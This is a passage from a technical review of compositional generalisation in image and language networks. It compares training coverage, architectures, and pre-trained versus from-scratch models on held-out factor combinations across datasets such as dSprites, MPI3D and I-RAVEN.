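A chain of training cells must lead from any training cell to any other, with each cell sharing a row or column with the next. Suppose that red and blue occurred only with cubes and balls, and green and yellow only with cones and rings. This also gives eight cells and k = 2. But adding any vector s to u(red) and u(blue), and subtracting it from v(cube) and v(ball), would leave all eight training codes unchanged while moving the code for a red cone by s. The training data therefore do not determine that code. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) attributes this condition on additive functions to work by Dong and Ma in 2022. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification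 and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) uses a continuous version of it for image decoders. The MLPs of Redhardt and colleagues failed for the same reason when two groups of modules were never combined in training.

Whether the training combinations connect all the values matters more than how many combinations include each value. In the 4 × 4 grid, one full row and one full column connect all eight values with seven cells, although three of the colours occur with only one shape. For an n × n grid, 2n − 1 cells can be enough.

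The vectors also have to point in sufficiently different directions. If changing red to blue had the same effect on the code as changing a cube to a ball, a blue cube and a red ball would have identical codes. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the colour and shape vectors together span 2n − 1 dimensions. Uselis and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when a factor has many values.

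The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the representation is additive on held-out images too. It shows how few combinations a classifier needs when it is given fixed features with this property. It does not show that training a ResNet-50 on two combinations per value would produce such features. In the experiments, strong additive structure appeared only when training included more than 75% of the combinations.

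The proof wrongly treats the 2n training codes as 2n independent equations, when one is redundant. In the example, the codes for the red cube, blue ball, green cone and yellow ring add up to the same total as the other four, because each group contains every value once. In a 2026 follow-up, Uselis and colleagues give the correct count, 2n − 1, and show that the vectors are unique only up to a shift, such as adding the same vector to every colour's vector and subtracting it from every shape's. Such a shift cancels in every sum, so the conclusion still holds.

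The follow-up also proves that, when each factor has two values, gradient descent on a linear readout finds a suitable classifier if the codes are additive and the change for each factor is perpendicular to the changes for the others. Training needs only one combination plus, for each factor, another that differs from it in that factor alone. With three factors, this makes four combinations, such as the four training cells of the c = 1 split in the earlier example (the large red ball, large red cube, small red ball and large blue ball). A network with such codes would therefore pass the harder test in that example with a standard linear readout.

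Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for two-valued factors, that such codes are necessary. The proof assumes that classifiers trained on any valid set of combinations label the whole grid correctly and agree on every probability. A network could succeed on one split without meeting these conditions.

### Image generators with a fixed number of images

In November 2026, Sethi and colleagues compared the effects of dataset size and coverage, the number of combinations seen in training, on diffusion models. They trained a transformer with about 22 million parameters to draw an object from a shape label and a colour label. An automatic check counted an image as correct only if both the shape and the colour were right. Four shapes and eight colours gave 32 combinations, and training included 8, 16 or 24 of them. The training set had 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images in total, so each training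 combination had between 208 and 1,875 images.

For a given total number of images, accuracy on held-out combinations rose with the number of training combinations, even though each combination then had fewer images. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. With 10,000 images spread over 24 combinations, the models drew every held-out combination correctly.

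A second experiment varied the numbers of shapes and colours but kept the number of images at about 15,000. The table shows seven of its twelve settings. The third column gives the smallest number of cells that could connect all the values, which is the number of shapes plus the number of colours minus one.

| Shapes × colours | Training combinations | Needed to connect | Combinations per shape | Held-out accuracy (%) |
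|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 8 | 11 | 2 | 38.4 |
| 8 × 8 | 16 | 15 | 2 | 42.0 |
| 4 × 16 | 16 | 19 | 4 | 59.1 |
| 4 × 8 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 89.6 |
| 8 × 8 | 32 | 15 | 4 | 100.0 |
| 8 × 16 | 32 | 23 | 4 | 100.0 |
| 4 × 8 | 24 | 11 | 6 | 100.0 |

Every setting with at least six training combinations per shape reached 100% accuracy. Across the twelve settings, combinations per shape (R² = 0.62) and total combinations (R² = 0.60) predicted accuracy better than the share of the grid did (R² = 0.49). The low scores are imprecise; in the first row, the standard deviation over three runs was as large as the mean.

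In the first and third rows the training cells cannot connect, so even an additive rule would leave some held-out combinations undetermined. The models still drew 38% and 59% of them correctly, far more than chance, so something other than the training combinations must have favoured the right answer. An inductive bias, whether from the architecture or the training method, can make the most difference in such cases.

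Sethi and colleagues also tested seven other pairs of factors. Held-out accuracy generally rose as coverage went from a nominal 25% to 75%. For colour and number of objects, for example, accuracy on the number rose from 38.2% to 97.4%. The number of images and training steps rose with coverage, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of coverage.

The combination of shape and number of objects was the exception. At 75% coverage, the shape was right in only 10.0% of images and the number in 46.4%. In most of these images, neighbouring objects touched and merged into one outline, which the automatic check could not match to any shape. Results for size and shape improved, but this combination remained difficult, possibly because the same size setting covers a different area for each shape. At 75% coverage, the size was right in 72.3% of images. Image classifiers also performed poorly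 on this pair.

### Architectures compared on the same combinations

Networks trained on the same combinations can score very differently, so coverage is not all that matters. On the c = 1 split of I-RAVEN, for example, the separate-pathway model of Camposampiero and colleagues scored 65 points higher than a single ResNet-18 trained on the same data.

The experiments on coverage included no such contrast. Uselis and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with vision transformers, and in each case a single shared network fed both output heads. They tested neither a plain MLP nor a model with separate pathways. Sethi and colleagues used only transformers to test recombination. They also compared their transformer with a convolutional U-Net on single factors beyond the training range. The differences were large, but neither model was better on every factor. The transformer got 68.0% of rotations right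 and the U-Net 11.2%, while the U-Net got the number of objects right 79.6% of the time and the transformer 52.5%. It is unknown whether the two would also differ on held-out combinations.

The studies also choose the final version of each network differently. Uselis and colleagues pick the version with the best accuracy on the test combinations, because they want to know what a network can achieve under favourable conditions. Camposampiero and colleagues choose using only familiar combinations. Choosing on the test set raises scores, and it can hide a difference between an architecture that keeps a general solution as training continues and one that finds it but then loses it.

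These studies cannot show whether training variety or architecture has the larger effect. Training on 24 of 32 combinations instead of 8 raised a diffusion model's accuracy by about 62 points, and using separate pathways raised a classifier's by 65. Each gain depends on the task, the score and how wide a range the experimenters tested.

Coverage also doesn't show which combinations are missing from a training set. In a 10 × 10 grid, 91% coverage could mean that nine scattered cells are missing or that one 3 × 3 block is. When the gaps are scattered, each held-out combination has close neighbours in training, which helps for ordered factors such as size. Sethi and colleagues found that the number of combinations mattered more than which ones were chosen, and five random selections of 16 out of 32 gave scores between 87.5% and 100%. But random selections rarely leave a large block empty. The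 decoder that Liang and colleagues tested failed on most of such a block, and Camposampiero and colleagues used splits that remove whole corners of the grid.

### Varying coverage and architecture together

A direct test would train several architectures, including an MLP and a separate-pathway model, at several levels of coverage with the same total number of images. It would keep the training cells connected, use several selections of combinations, and choose the final version of each model without using the test set. If the gap between architectures closed as coverage rose, architecture would mainly determine how many combinations a network needs. If a gap remained with most of the grid in training, as on FSprites, more varied data would not fully substitute for a suitable design.

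Comparing architectures by accuracy alone could mislead, because any gap between them must shrink as both approach 100%. A better measure would be the number of training combinations each architecture needs to reach a given accuracy, such as 90%.

Existing results cover parts of this design. On the coloured digits, the five-point difference between the vision transformer and the ResNet-50 at k = 4 almost vanished at k = 8. Madan and colleagues varied both the number of combinations and the architecture while keeping the number of images constant, but they tested only convolutional models. More combinations substantially improved accuracy on held-out ones, and separate networks outperformed shared ones. On Redhardt and colleagues' artificial module tasks, MLPs could match transformers but needed more training tasks.

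No 2026 image study seems to have varied the coverage of training combinations across a wide range of architectures. The recent work on sequences varies the training data but tests only transformers. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), small transformers learned their training compositions on two benchmarks. On the "uniform" benchmark, they got every new composition wrong throughout training, while on the "diverse" one, their accuracy on new compositions also rose.

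Transformers handle familiar words in new places better than they handle new sentence structures, which looks like a weakness of the architecture. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, point out that the usual datasets contain many types of word but few types of structure. When they varied the diversity of each, diversity correlated with generalisation equally for words and structures. The apparent weakness may therefore come from the training data, and comparing architectures at a single level of diversity could not show this.

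## Pre-trained and from-scratch models on the same held-out combinations

Pre-training improves an image network's performance on held-out combinations in some experiments and worsens it in others, even on the same dataset. Camposampiero and colleagues found that from-scratch models did better than pre-trained ones on all six of their datasets, including MPI3D, where Schott and colleagues had found that pre-training helped. Most of the evidence comes from matched pairs, in which one copy of an architecture starts from random weights and another from pre-trained weights. Because the architecture is the same, a difference in scores must come from the pre-training, from how the researchers trained each copy afterwards, or from chance.

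### Matched pairs at c = 1

Camposampiero and colleagues fine-tuned three pre-trained convolutional models on each dataset. The models had been trained to classify ImageNet-1k, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives exact match (%) at c = 1, averaged over three runs, with the from-scratch score first in each cell and the pre-trained score second.

| Dataset | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 |
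|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 21.3 / 8.6 | 28.4 / 9.4 | 56.1 / 17.9 |
| I-RAVEN | 34.1 / 7.7 | 40.1 / 5.4 | 3.8 / 2.3 |
| Shapes3D | 80.1 / 67.6 | 74.5 / 65.3 | 79.9 / 62.3 |
| Cars3D | 35.0 / 10.2 | 34.3 / 11.3 | 38.1 / 6.4 |
| MPI3D | 42.5 / 27.7 | 45.9 / 24.6 | 54.9 / 23.5 |
| CLEVR | 36.0 / 15.2 | 39.4 / 16.1 | 25.9 / 4.4 |

The from-scratch model scored higher in all 18 pairs, by 21 points on average. A few of the differences could be due to chance, such as DenseNet-121's 1.5 points on I-RAVEN (standard error 5.9) and ResNet-152's 9 points on Shapes3D (standard error 5.0). Most of the others are far larger than their margins of error.

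The pre-trained models had learned the tasks on five of the six datasets, where they labelled at least 97.9% of new images of familiar combinations correctly. On the sixth, Cars3D, they fitted their training images almost perfectly but labelled only 55% to 69% of new images of familiar combinations correctly, compared with about 92% for the from-scratch models. Part of their deficit on Cars3D is therefore unrelated to recombination. But they also lost more accuracy when the combinations were new. The pre-trained ResNet-101 kept only 15% of its familiar-combination accuracy on held-out combinations, while the from-scratch version kept 38%.

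On Shapes3D and I-RAVEN, the pre-trained models no longer had a clear lead over the plain MLP. The MLP scored 68.8% on Shapes3D, slightly above all three pre-trained models, but its standard error was 6.2 points, so this is closer to a tie. On I-RAVEN, the MLP scored 6.8%, between the two pre-trained ResNets. Both ResNets were well ahead of the MLP on I-RAVEN when trained from scratch, so the benefit of a deep convolutional architecture can disappear when the network starts from ImageNet weights.

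Pre-training also changed how the three architectures compare. DenseNet-121 had the best from-scratch score on Cars3D and MPI3D but the worst pre-trained score on both, though only narrowly on MPI3D. Averaged over the six datasets, the gap between the best and worst architectures shrank from 18 points to 7 with pre-training. Lower scores leave less room for such gaps, but the changes in order mean a ranking of from-scratch models may not hold for pre-trained ones.

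### Easier splits and single pairs of factors

The splits at higher values of c provide another 39 matched pairs, and the from-scratch model had the higher score in every one. For the pre-trained ResNet-101 on MPI3D at c = 3, a failed training run pulled down the average, but the two successful runs still averaged at most about 64%, compared with 89.5% for the from-scratch model.

The gap by which pre-trained models trailed from-scratch models did not shrink consistently as the test got easier. On Shapes3D the average gap fell from 13 points at c = 1 to 3 points at c = 4, where the from-scratch models scored 100%. On MPI3D it fell from more than 22 points at c = 1 to 9 points at c = 5, but on CLEVR it grew from 22 points at c = 1 to 36 points at c = 3.

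The contrast is sharpest on I-RAVEN. When c rose from 1 to 2, giving the models closer training examples, the from-scratch ResNet-101's accuracy on held-out combinations improved from 34.1% to 59.4%, while the pre-trained version's stayed at about 7%. The pre-trained network identified nearly every familiar combination correctly in both cases.

On Shapes3D, the MLP nearly tied with the pre-trained models only at c = 1. At c = 3, a different split of the same images, the MLP scored 61.9%, while the pre-trained models scored between 86.6% and 89.4%.

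The pair-wise results mostly match those at c = 1. The next table shows exact match (%) for the two ResNets, again with the from-scratch score first.

| Dataset | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 59.7 / 26.3 | 55.9 / 28.9 |
| dSprites | 0.0 / 0.0 | 17.8 / 0.0 |
| I-RAVEN | 47.4 / 16.4 | 44.0 / 9.2 |
| Shapes3D | 70.9 / 68.5 | 69.0 / 69.1 |
| MPI3D | 35.0 / 16.4 | 34.9 / 18.3 |

Pre-training clearly lowered the scores on Cars3D, I-RAVEN and MPI3D but made no clear difference on Shapes3D. The dSprites test uses only shape and size, the pair that most networks failed on, and pre-training did not help the ResNets with it. ResNet-152's score of 17.8% has a standard error of 11.6 points, so it is too uncertain to count as evidence that pre-training hurt.

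DenseNet-121 is missing from this table because its pre-trained version did not learn the pair-wise tasks. It labelled only 49% to 79% of its own training images correctly, depending on the dataset, so its low scores on held-out combinations (6.6% on Cars3D and 40.5% on Shapes3D, for example) are weak evidence about recombination. The pre-trained model did fit its training images almost perfectly in the orthotopic experiments at c = 1.

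Each pair-wise run also set aside one more combination for validation, which allows a second comparison of the same networks. On I-RAVEN, the from-scratch ResNet-101 was again far ahead, with 86.7% against 61.6%, but on MPI3D the two versions were almost level, with 19.4% and 18.7%. For ResNet-152 on Shapes3D, the pre-trained version was ahead by 7 points, which is within the margin of error. The size of the pre-trained models' disadvantage evidently depends on which combinations are missing from training, even when the factors and images are the same.

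### The opposite result on MPI3D

Schott and colleagues also compared pre-trained convolutional models with randomly initialised copies. They fine-tuned all the weights of the pre-trained models, for a tenth as many steps as they trained the from-scratch models. Their composition split is at the easy end of the similarity index, so it is closest to Camposampiero and colleagues' split with the highest c (c = 3 on dSprites and c = 5 on MPI3D).

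The table shows both results for three pairs, with the from-scratch score first. Only the direction of the change is comparable between the two measures.

| Model and dataset | Composition split, R² × 100 | Split with the highest c, exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, dSprites | 56.8 / 43.0 | 95.3 / 63.1 |
| ResNet-101, MPI3D | 26.1 / 37.0 | 89.2 / 85.7 |
| DenseNet-121, MPI3D | 44.0 / 49.0 | 98.4 / 86.6 |

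Both studies found that pre-training lowered ResNet-101's score on dSprites, but their results differ on MPI3D. In one study, pre-training raised both scores on the composition split, while in the other it lowered DenseNet-121's exact match by 12 points at c = 5 and ResNet-101's by about 4, which is within the margin of error. The difference between the studies is clearer on the harder tests, where pre-training lowered ResNet-101's score by 15 points at c = 1 and by 19 in the pair-wise experiments.

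DenseNet-121 is the closest match between the two studies, because both studies started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. The ResNets differ more, because Schott and colleagues used a ResNet-101 with three times the standard width, pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset.

Pre-training helped on the composition split of MPI3D but left large errors. The pre-trained ResNet-101's mean squared error was 63% of the factors' variance, compared with 74% for the version trained from scratch. Architecture made a larger difference than pre-training. DenseNet-121 trained from scratch scored 18 points above the from-scratch ResNet-101 and 7 points above the pre-trained one. The pre-trained DenseNet-121 scored slightly higher than the best from-scratch model in the study, the rotation-equivariant network, which scored 45.9.

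The largest gain came when MPI3D images contained factor values beyond the training range, where pre-training raised ResNet-50's score from 22.0 to 54.1. This test measures extrapolation, so the gain is not evidence that pre-training helps a network recombine familiar values. Camposampiero and colleagues found no such gain at c = 0, where every network scored 0% on MPI3D with or without pre-training. Their networks' outputs are limited to a list of values for each factor, and the training data contains no examples of the reserved values.

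Schott and colleagues also tried freezing the pre-trained weights and training only the last layer. This consistently performed worse than fine-tuning, so they left the results out of the paper.

### Frozen features from ImageNet, DINO and CLIP

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis and colleagues relied entirely on frozen probes to test pre-trained models. They used four networks:

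- a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet-1k
- a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels
- a large vision transformer trained with DINOv2, a later version of that method
- a large vision transformer trained with CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions

The researchers trained a probe, either linear or an MLP with one or two hidden layers of 512 units, to predict two factors from the frozen features of the training combinations. They then tested it on the held-out combinations and, as with their from-scratch networks, kept the version that did best there.

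The most detailed figures are for FSprites, the dataset of irregular drawn shapes, where two factors with 14 values each give 196 combinations. The table shows accuracy (%) on held-out combinations for a probe with two hidden layers, and the columns give the share of combinations used in training. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

| Frozen network | 25% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
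| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 55 | 65 | 75 | 82 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 67 | 80 | 88 | 92 |
| Vision transformer, DINOv2 | 70 | 83 | 91 | 95 |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | 64 | 74 | 79 | 84 |

A ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 80.1% when its training set included 93% of the combinations. The version pre-trained on ImageNet scored only two points higher, whereas the version pre-trained with DINO scored 12 points higher. For a ResNet-50 on this dataset, the kind of pre-training therefore mattered more than whether the network was pre-trained.

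Pre-training partly made up for less variety in the training data. The DINO ResNet-50 reached 80% accuracy with 98 of the 196 combinations, while the from-scratch ResNet-50 needed 182. But all the pre-trained networks still improved as the training combinations became more varied, and with a quarter of the combinations, even the DINOv2 transformer scored only 70%.

The choice of probe also made a large difference. With linear probes and 93% of the combinations, the scores were 79% for the ImageNet ResNet-50, 80% for the DINO ResNet-50, 86% for DINOv2 and 76% for CLIP. The from-scratch network also had linear output layers, and only DINOv2 clearly outscored it in this like-for-like comparison. On new combinations, a small MLP could use information about the factors in the DINO ResNet-50's features that a linear probe could not.

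When trained from scratch, the vision transformer scored 14 points below the ResNet-50 on FSprites. With frozen pre-trained features, the DINOv2 transformer scored three points above the DINO ResNet-50. The comparison is confounded because the pre-trained transformer was much larger than the from-scratch one and was trained with a newer method than the DINO ResNet-50. Still, it is another case in which the ranking of from-scratch models does not hold for pre-trained ones.

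### Additive structure in the frozen features

Uselis and colleagues also tested directly whether the frozen features were linearly factored. They averaged the features of each training combination, using two combinations per factor value, and solved for one vector per value. They then classified new images by comparing their features with these vectors. With ten digits and ten colours, this method uses 20 of the 100 combinations. It would classify every held-out combination correctly if the conditions of their theorem held.

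No network achieved this, but all of them did better than chance on some factors:

- On PUG, a set of realistic renderings of animals in different scenes, all four networks identified the background more than 90% of the time. DINOv2 was best at identifying the animal.
- On the coloured digits, CLIP had the highest accuracy.
- On Shapes3D, CLIP was best at the object's colour and DINOv2 at its size.
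- On dSprites, which they limited to hearts of different sizes and orientations, DINOv2 did best.
- On MPI3D, all four networks were almost perfect on colour but did worse on shape.

On each of the first four datasets, the best network was more than 90% accurate on at least one factor, but that score can hide a failure on the other.

Uselis and colleagues combined the probe results from several datasets and found that every pre-trained network outperformed the from-scratch ResNet-50. They first divided each network's accuracy by its own maximum, so the combined plot mainly shows how much of its best performance each network keeps when training includes few combinations. A network could score higher on this measure without being more accurate. The FSprites figures show accuracies directly, and the ImageNet ResNet-50 has a small advantage in them.

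A combination held out of a task's training data is new to a from-scratch network, but a pre-trained network may have already encountered it during pre-training. CLIP's captioned training images may include a purple seven, for example, in which case success on that combination would not require recombination. Large collections still have many gaps, though. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, and found that most of the possible pairs never occurred. Some plausible ones, such as "melted apple", were rare or absent.

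### Pre-training and specialised architectures for language

For language tasks, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) compared pre-training with architectures designed for recombination in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*. They tested both approaches on SCAN and on CFQ, a benchmark in which a network translates English questions into database queries. Their pre-trained models had learned from ordinary text by predicting hidden words.

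On the SCAN splits that hold out a single word, such as the jump split, pre-training did about as well as architectures designed with SCAN in mind. On CFQ, whose hardest splits also use maximum compound divergence, pre-trained models did significantly better than comparable models without pre-training, while the specialised architectures brought no significant improvement.

On those SCAN splits alone, pre-training and specialised architectures would have looked interchangeable. The output format also mattered, since the best CFQ result in the study combined pre-training with a simplified form of the database query.

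## Why the order of pre-trained and from-scratch models changes between studies

Schott and colleagues found that pre-training helped networks with held-out combinations on MPI3D, while Camposampiero and colleagues found that it hurt, and no experiment has isolated the reason. Training records mostly rule out the possibility that the pre-trained models failed to learn the task. Experiments on other tasks show that changing what a network learns beforehand, or what a test holds out, can reverse which of two models does better. Both are therefore strong candidates for explaining the disagreement, but nobody has tested them on the splits where the two studies disagree. The effects of fine-tuning time, image size and scoring are still guesses.

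### The length and method of fine-tuning

Schott and colleagues trained their from-scratch networks for 500,000 steps and fine-tuned the pre-trained ones for only 50,000, yet the pre-trained networks did better on MPI3D. The shorter schedule may have helped them, because further training can overwrite useful features learned from photographs.

Freezing the weights prevents overwriting completely. When Schott and colleagues trained only the last layer, scores were consistently worse than with fine-tuning, so some change to the features must have helped. But they compared only no change with 50,000 steps of fine-tuning, and the best amount could be anywhere in between, or more than 50,000 steps.

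Fine-tuning could also change the features too little. A network pre-trained on photographs may already respond differently to almost every combination in the training set. It can then fit the labels with small adjustments, and once the training errors are gone, further training does little to separate shape from size. The kernel models of Lippl and Stachenfeld are the limiting case, in which the features stay fixed and the network partly memorises whole combinations. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring how much the hidden layers change during fine-tuning and whether networks that change more generalise better to new combinations.

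More training steps might eventually force such a change, but the existing evidence covers only models trained from scratch. Camposampiero and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 from random weights for up to 240 times the usual number of steps, and it did not improve. This does not show whether a pre-trained copy would.

The rule for choosing the final version of each network could also affect the order. Camposampiero and colleagues keep the version with the best accuracy on familiar combinations. When many versions reach 100%, as on I-RAVEN, this accuracy does not distinguish versions that recombine well from those that do not. They also tried choosing by accuracy on a separate held-out combination, but the chosen versions averaged 10.0 points below the best test score reached during training, compared with 9.3 points under the standard rule. These averages combine pre-trained and from-scratch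 models, so they do not show whether the rule puts one kind at a disadvantage.

### Poor fit to the training data

A network can score low on held-out combinations for any of three reasons: it has not learned its training images, it has memorised them without learning to label new images of familiar combinations, or it fails only when the combination is new. The training records of Camposampiero and colleagues contain an example of each. The table gives accuracy (%), with the from-scratch model first in each cell.

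| Network and test | Training images | New images, familiar combinations | Problem with the pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, dSprites, shape and size only | 100 / 59.3 | 100 / 59.3 | did not learn the task |
| ResNet-101, Cars3D, c = 1 | 99.5 / 99.5 | 92.9 / 67.4 | poor on all new images |
| ResNet-101, I-RAVEN, c = 1 | 99.9 / 100 | 100 / 100 | poor only on new combinations |
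| DenseNet-121, dSprites, c = 1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | poor only on new combinations |

The failure in the first row seems more likely to come from a difference in procedure than from chance. All five runs ended within about half a point of 59%, going by their standard error of 0.14 points. On dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, the pre-trained DenseNet-121 was also about as accurate on new images of familiar combinations as on training images, so it was not memorising. Training only a small readout on frozen features would produce this pattern, because such a readout can reach only a certain accuracy however long it trains. The paper describes these models as fine-tuned, so this is a guess, but it would explain why the same network fitted dSprites perfectly in the c = 1 experiments.

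A model that fits its training images poorly can still recombine better than one that fits them well. In the pair-wise tests on MPI3D, the pre-trained DenseNet-121 learned only 79% of its training images but labelled 25.9% of held-out combinations correctly. The two pre-trained ResNets learned almost all of their training images but did worse on the held-out combinations.

The pre-trained ResNet-101 fit its training images on Cars3D, so it did not underfit. It trailed by about 25 points on both familiar and held-out combinations, so much of its low score may come from whatever made it worse at recognising cars in general.

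The clearest evidence against poor fit as a general explanation comes from I-RAVEN, where the pre-trained ResNet-101 scored perfectly on familiar combinations but was 26 points behind on held-out ones. The c = 1 results for DenseNet-121 on dSprites show the same pattern, with a gap of 38 points. Poor fit is the only candidate cause that the published results test directly on the datasets in question.

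### Small images and features learned from photographs

ImageNet pre-training usually uses images of 224 × 224 pixels, but Camposampiero and colleagues resized most of their images to 64 × 64. A ResNet shrinks its input 32-fold in each direction, so its last convolutional layer produces a 7 × 7 grid for the larger size but only a 2 × 2 grid for the smaller. This coarse grid is the same for both models, but the pre-trained one starts with filters suited to objects and textures that cover many more pixels, while the from-scratch one learns all its filters on small images.

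If image size were the main problem, the gap should be smaller for larger images. The CLEVR images were larger, at 128 × 128, but the pre-trained models did no better on them relative to the from-scratch models. This is weak evidence, because CLEVR also differs from the other datasets in its objects and factors. A proper test would be to enlarge the same images before giving them to both networks.

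Other details of the input could also put pre-trained networks at a disadvantage:

- The published pre-processing steps include resizing, blurring, cropping and rotation, but not the usual rescaling of pixel values to match ImageNet. If the code also omits it, the pre-trained filters receive values in an unfamiliar range.
- The images in dSprites and I-RAVEN have one channel, while a pre-trained first layer expects three. Researchers can repeat the channel, or replace the first layer and lose what it had learned.

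Neither could be the whole explanation. The second does not apply to colour images, and the pre-trained models also did worse on MPI3D, Cars3D and CLEVR.

The content of the photographs may matter more than their format. A network that classifies ImageNet has to give an owl the same label wherever it appears in the image and however distant it is. The network therefore benefits from features that vary little with position and size, but dSprites requires it to predict both. Networks can recover position and size during fine-tuning, but they may learn them in a way that is tied to particular shapes.

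The resemblance between MPI3D's real photographs and ImageNet cannot by itself explain the disagreement, because both studies used photographs from MPI3D and reached opposite results. The resemblance may still affect how much pre-training helps on MPI3D compared with dSprites.

When Uselis and colleagues probed frozen networks, DINO features scored ten points higher than ImageNet features. This is the best direct evidence that the kind of pre-training matters. Fine-tuning cannot explain the difference because the weights were frozen, but the difference may not carry over to fine-tuned networks.

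### Pre-training on the parts of a task

Pre-training can help greatly when it teaches the components that the test later recombines. Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 128 units and a task built from 12 rules.

Each version of the task, called a context, combines one of four logic rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four movement rules. For example, in the context "both", "red" and "left index finger", the correct response depends on whether both stimuli are red. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 contexts and four possible responses, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The network receives the rules and stimuli as binary inputs, so it doesn't have to extract them from pixels.

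One form of pre-training taught single rules, such as which response goes with "left index finger", and another taught pairs of rules. Ito and colleagues then tested the networks on the full task, first without further training and then after training on four of the 64 contexts.

| Pre-training | All contexts, no training on the full task (%) | New contexts, after training on four (%) |
|---|---|---|
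| None | 23.3 | 28.8 |
| Single rules | 31.5 | 58.0 |
| Pairs of rules | 70.6 | 86.8 |

A network pre-trained on both single rules and pairs reached 92.2% without any training on the full task. People who had practised four contexts scored 84.2% on new ones.

The network without pre-training reached 94.4% accuracy on the four contexts it was trained on but was barely above chance on the others. Its four contexts, like those given to the human participants, were just enough to include each rule once. Each rule therefore always appeared with the same two partners, and the network could not learn which rule determined which part of the response, which pre-training on single rules would have shown.

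The gain from pre-training on pairs of rules is weaker evidence of recombination, because a network that has already learned "red" with "left index finger" has seen part of the held-out context, much like an image network tested at a higher similarity index. Pre-training on single rules is the stricter test, and it roughly doubled accuracy after practice on four contexts.

All these networks had the same architecture, which could solve the task without pre-training if trained on enough contexts. An MLP trained from random weights on 60 contexts scored 96.0% on the remaining four, but it needed up to 4.23 times as many training examples as the best pre-trained network used in total, including pre-training. In this task, prior training and varied combinations could therefore partly replace each other.

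Ito and colleagues also measured whether changing one rule shifted the network's internal representation in the same direction regardless of the other rules, as it does when the representation is linearly factored. During pre-training, this measure rose with accuracy on the full task (correlation 0.88). Both could have risen because training continued, so the correlation does not prove that the factored representation caused the higher accuracy.

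These results show that the right pre-training can turn failure into success, but designers had to know the rules in advance to create it. Training on ImageNet does not teach a model to report the height of a camera or the position of a robot arm. This mismatch is a plausible reason for poor results, but Ito and colleagues did not test mismatched pre-training.

### ImageNet and CLIP on the same task

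Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) compared kinds of image pre-training more closely in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to decide whether two objects in a picture were identical. Each network started from random weights or from weights pre-trained on ImageNet or with CLIP.

The researchers tried 30 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate schedule and optimiser for each architecture and kind of starting weights to find the best one, and they fine-tuned all the weights. Poor settings are therefore less likely to explain the differences. The training set had 6,400 images, and the test used objects absent from it. The objects were of four types: closed squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real objects.

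Neither architecture did better than chance on new squiggles when trained from random weights. Pre-training on ImageNet raised accuracy substantially across the four types of object, and CLIP pre-training raised it further, to nearly 100%. Both kinds of pre-training helped, unlike on the datasets of Camposampiero and colleagues. The reason for CLIP's advantage is unclear, because Tartaglini and colleagues did not separate the effects of data quantity, data variety and language. CLIP was trained on 400 million images, compared with 1.2 or 14 million for the ImageNet models, and on captions that can contain words such as "same" and "two of".

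Pre-training also changed the order of the architectures. When trained from random weights, the vision transformer was only about five points above chance on half of the tasks, while the ResNet-50 beat chance on all but one. After pre-training, the transformer consistently did better than the ResNet.

The fine-tuning data mattered just as much. The next table shows the CLIP vision transformer's accuracy (%) on types of object it was not fine-tuned on, where guessing gives 50%.

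| Fine-tuned on | Tested on squiggles | Tested on shapes | Average over the three other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | | 99.1 | 97.8 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | | 68.5 |
| Photographs of objects | 50.0 | 99.8 | 72.6 |

The same starting weights can lead to almost perfect generalisation or to chance-level accuracy, depending on the fine-tuning set. One likely reason is that coloured shapes let a model compare colour and texture instead of shape. After fine-tuning on coloured shapes, the CLIP transformer answered "same" for 89% of pairs that matched in colour and texture but differed in shape. After fine-tuning on grey versions without colour or texture, it did so for 2%.

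Pre-training weakened another shortcut but did not remove the bias towards surface features. A vision transformer trained from scratch on the coloured shapes classified 86% of pairs that matched only in colour as "same", compared with 12% for the CLIP version. If pre-training changes which shortcuts a network tends to use, it will help on splits where the new shortcuts give the right answer and hurt where they don't. This could explain opposite results on two splits of MPI3D, but that is an inference, because Tartaglini and colleagues tested a relation between new objects rather than held-out combinations.

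### Earlier exposure to the test items

A pre-trained model can score well on a "new" item because the item appeared in its pre-training data. For example, a language test that withholds a word such as "jump" from the training set is designed for a network with little prior exposure to that word, but a model pre-trained on ordinary text has probably been trained on thousands of sentences containing it.

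Kim, Linzen and Smolensky raised this problem in 2022 for COGS, whose test set includes words that appear in training only in limited contexts. When they replaced such words with made-up strings, the scores of pre-trained models fell. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, confirmed the result and extended it to SCAN and to GeoQuery, a set of human-written geography questions. They tried replacement strings made of random letters and of alternating consonants and vowels. The pre-trained models got much worse, while models trained from scratch did not.

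Because only the words changed, the drop directly shows that familiarity with the words had raised the pre-trained models' scores. It may overstate the effect of familiarity, however, because made-up strings are also unusual inputs for a pre-trained model, which may split them into fragments it has rarely seen together. A from-scratch model has no earlier training that would make the strings unusual.

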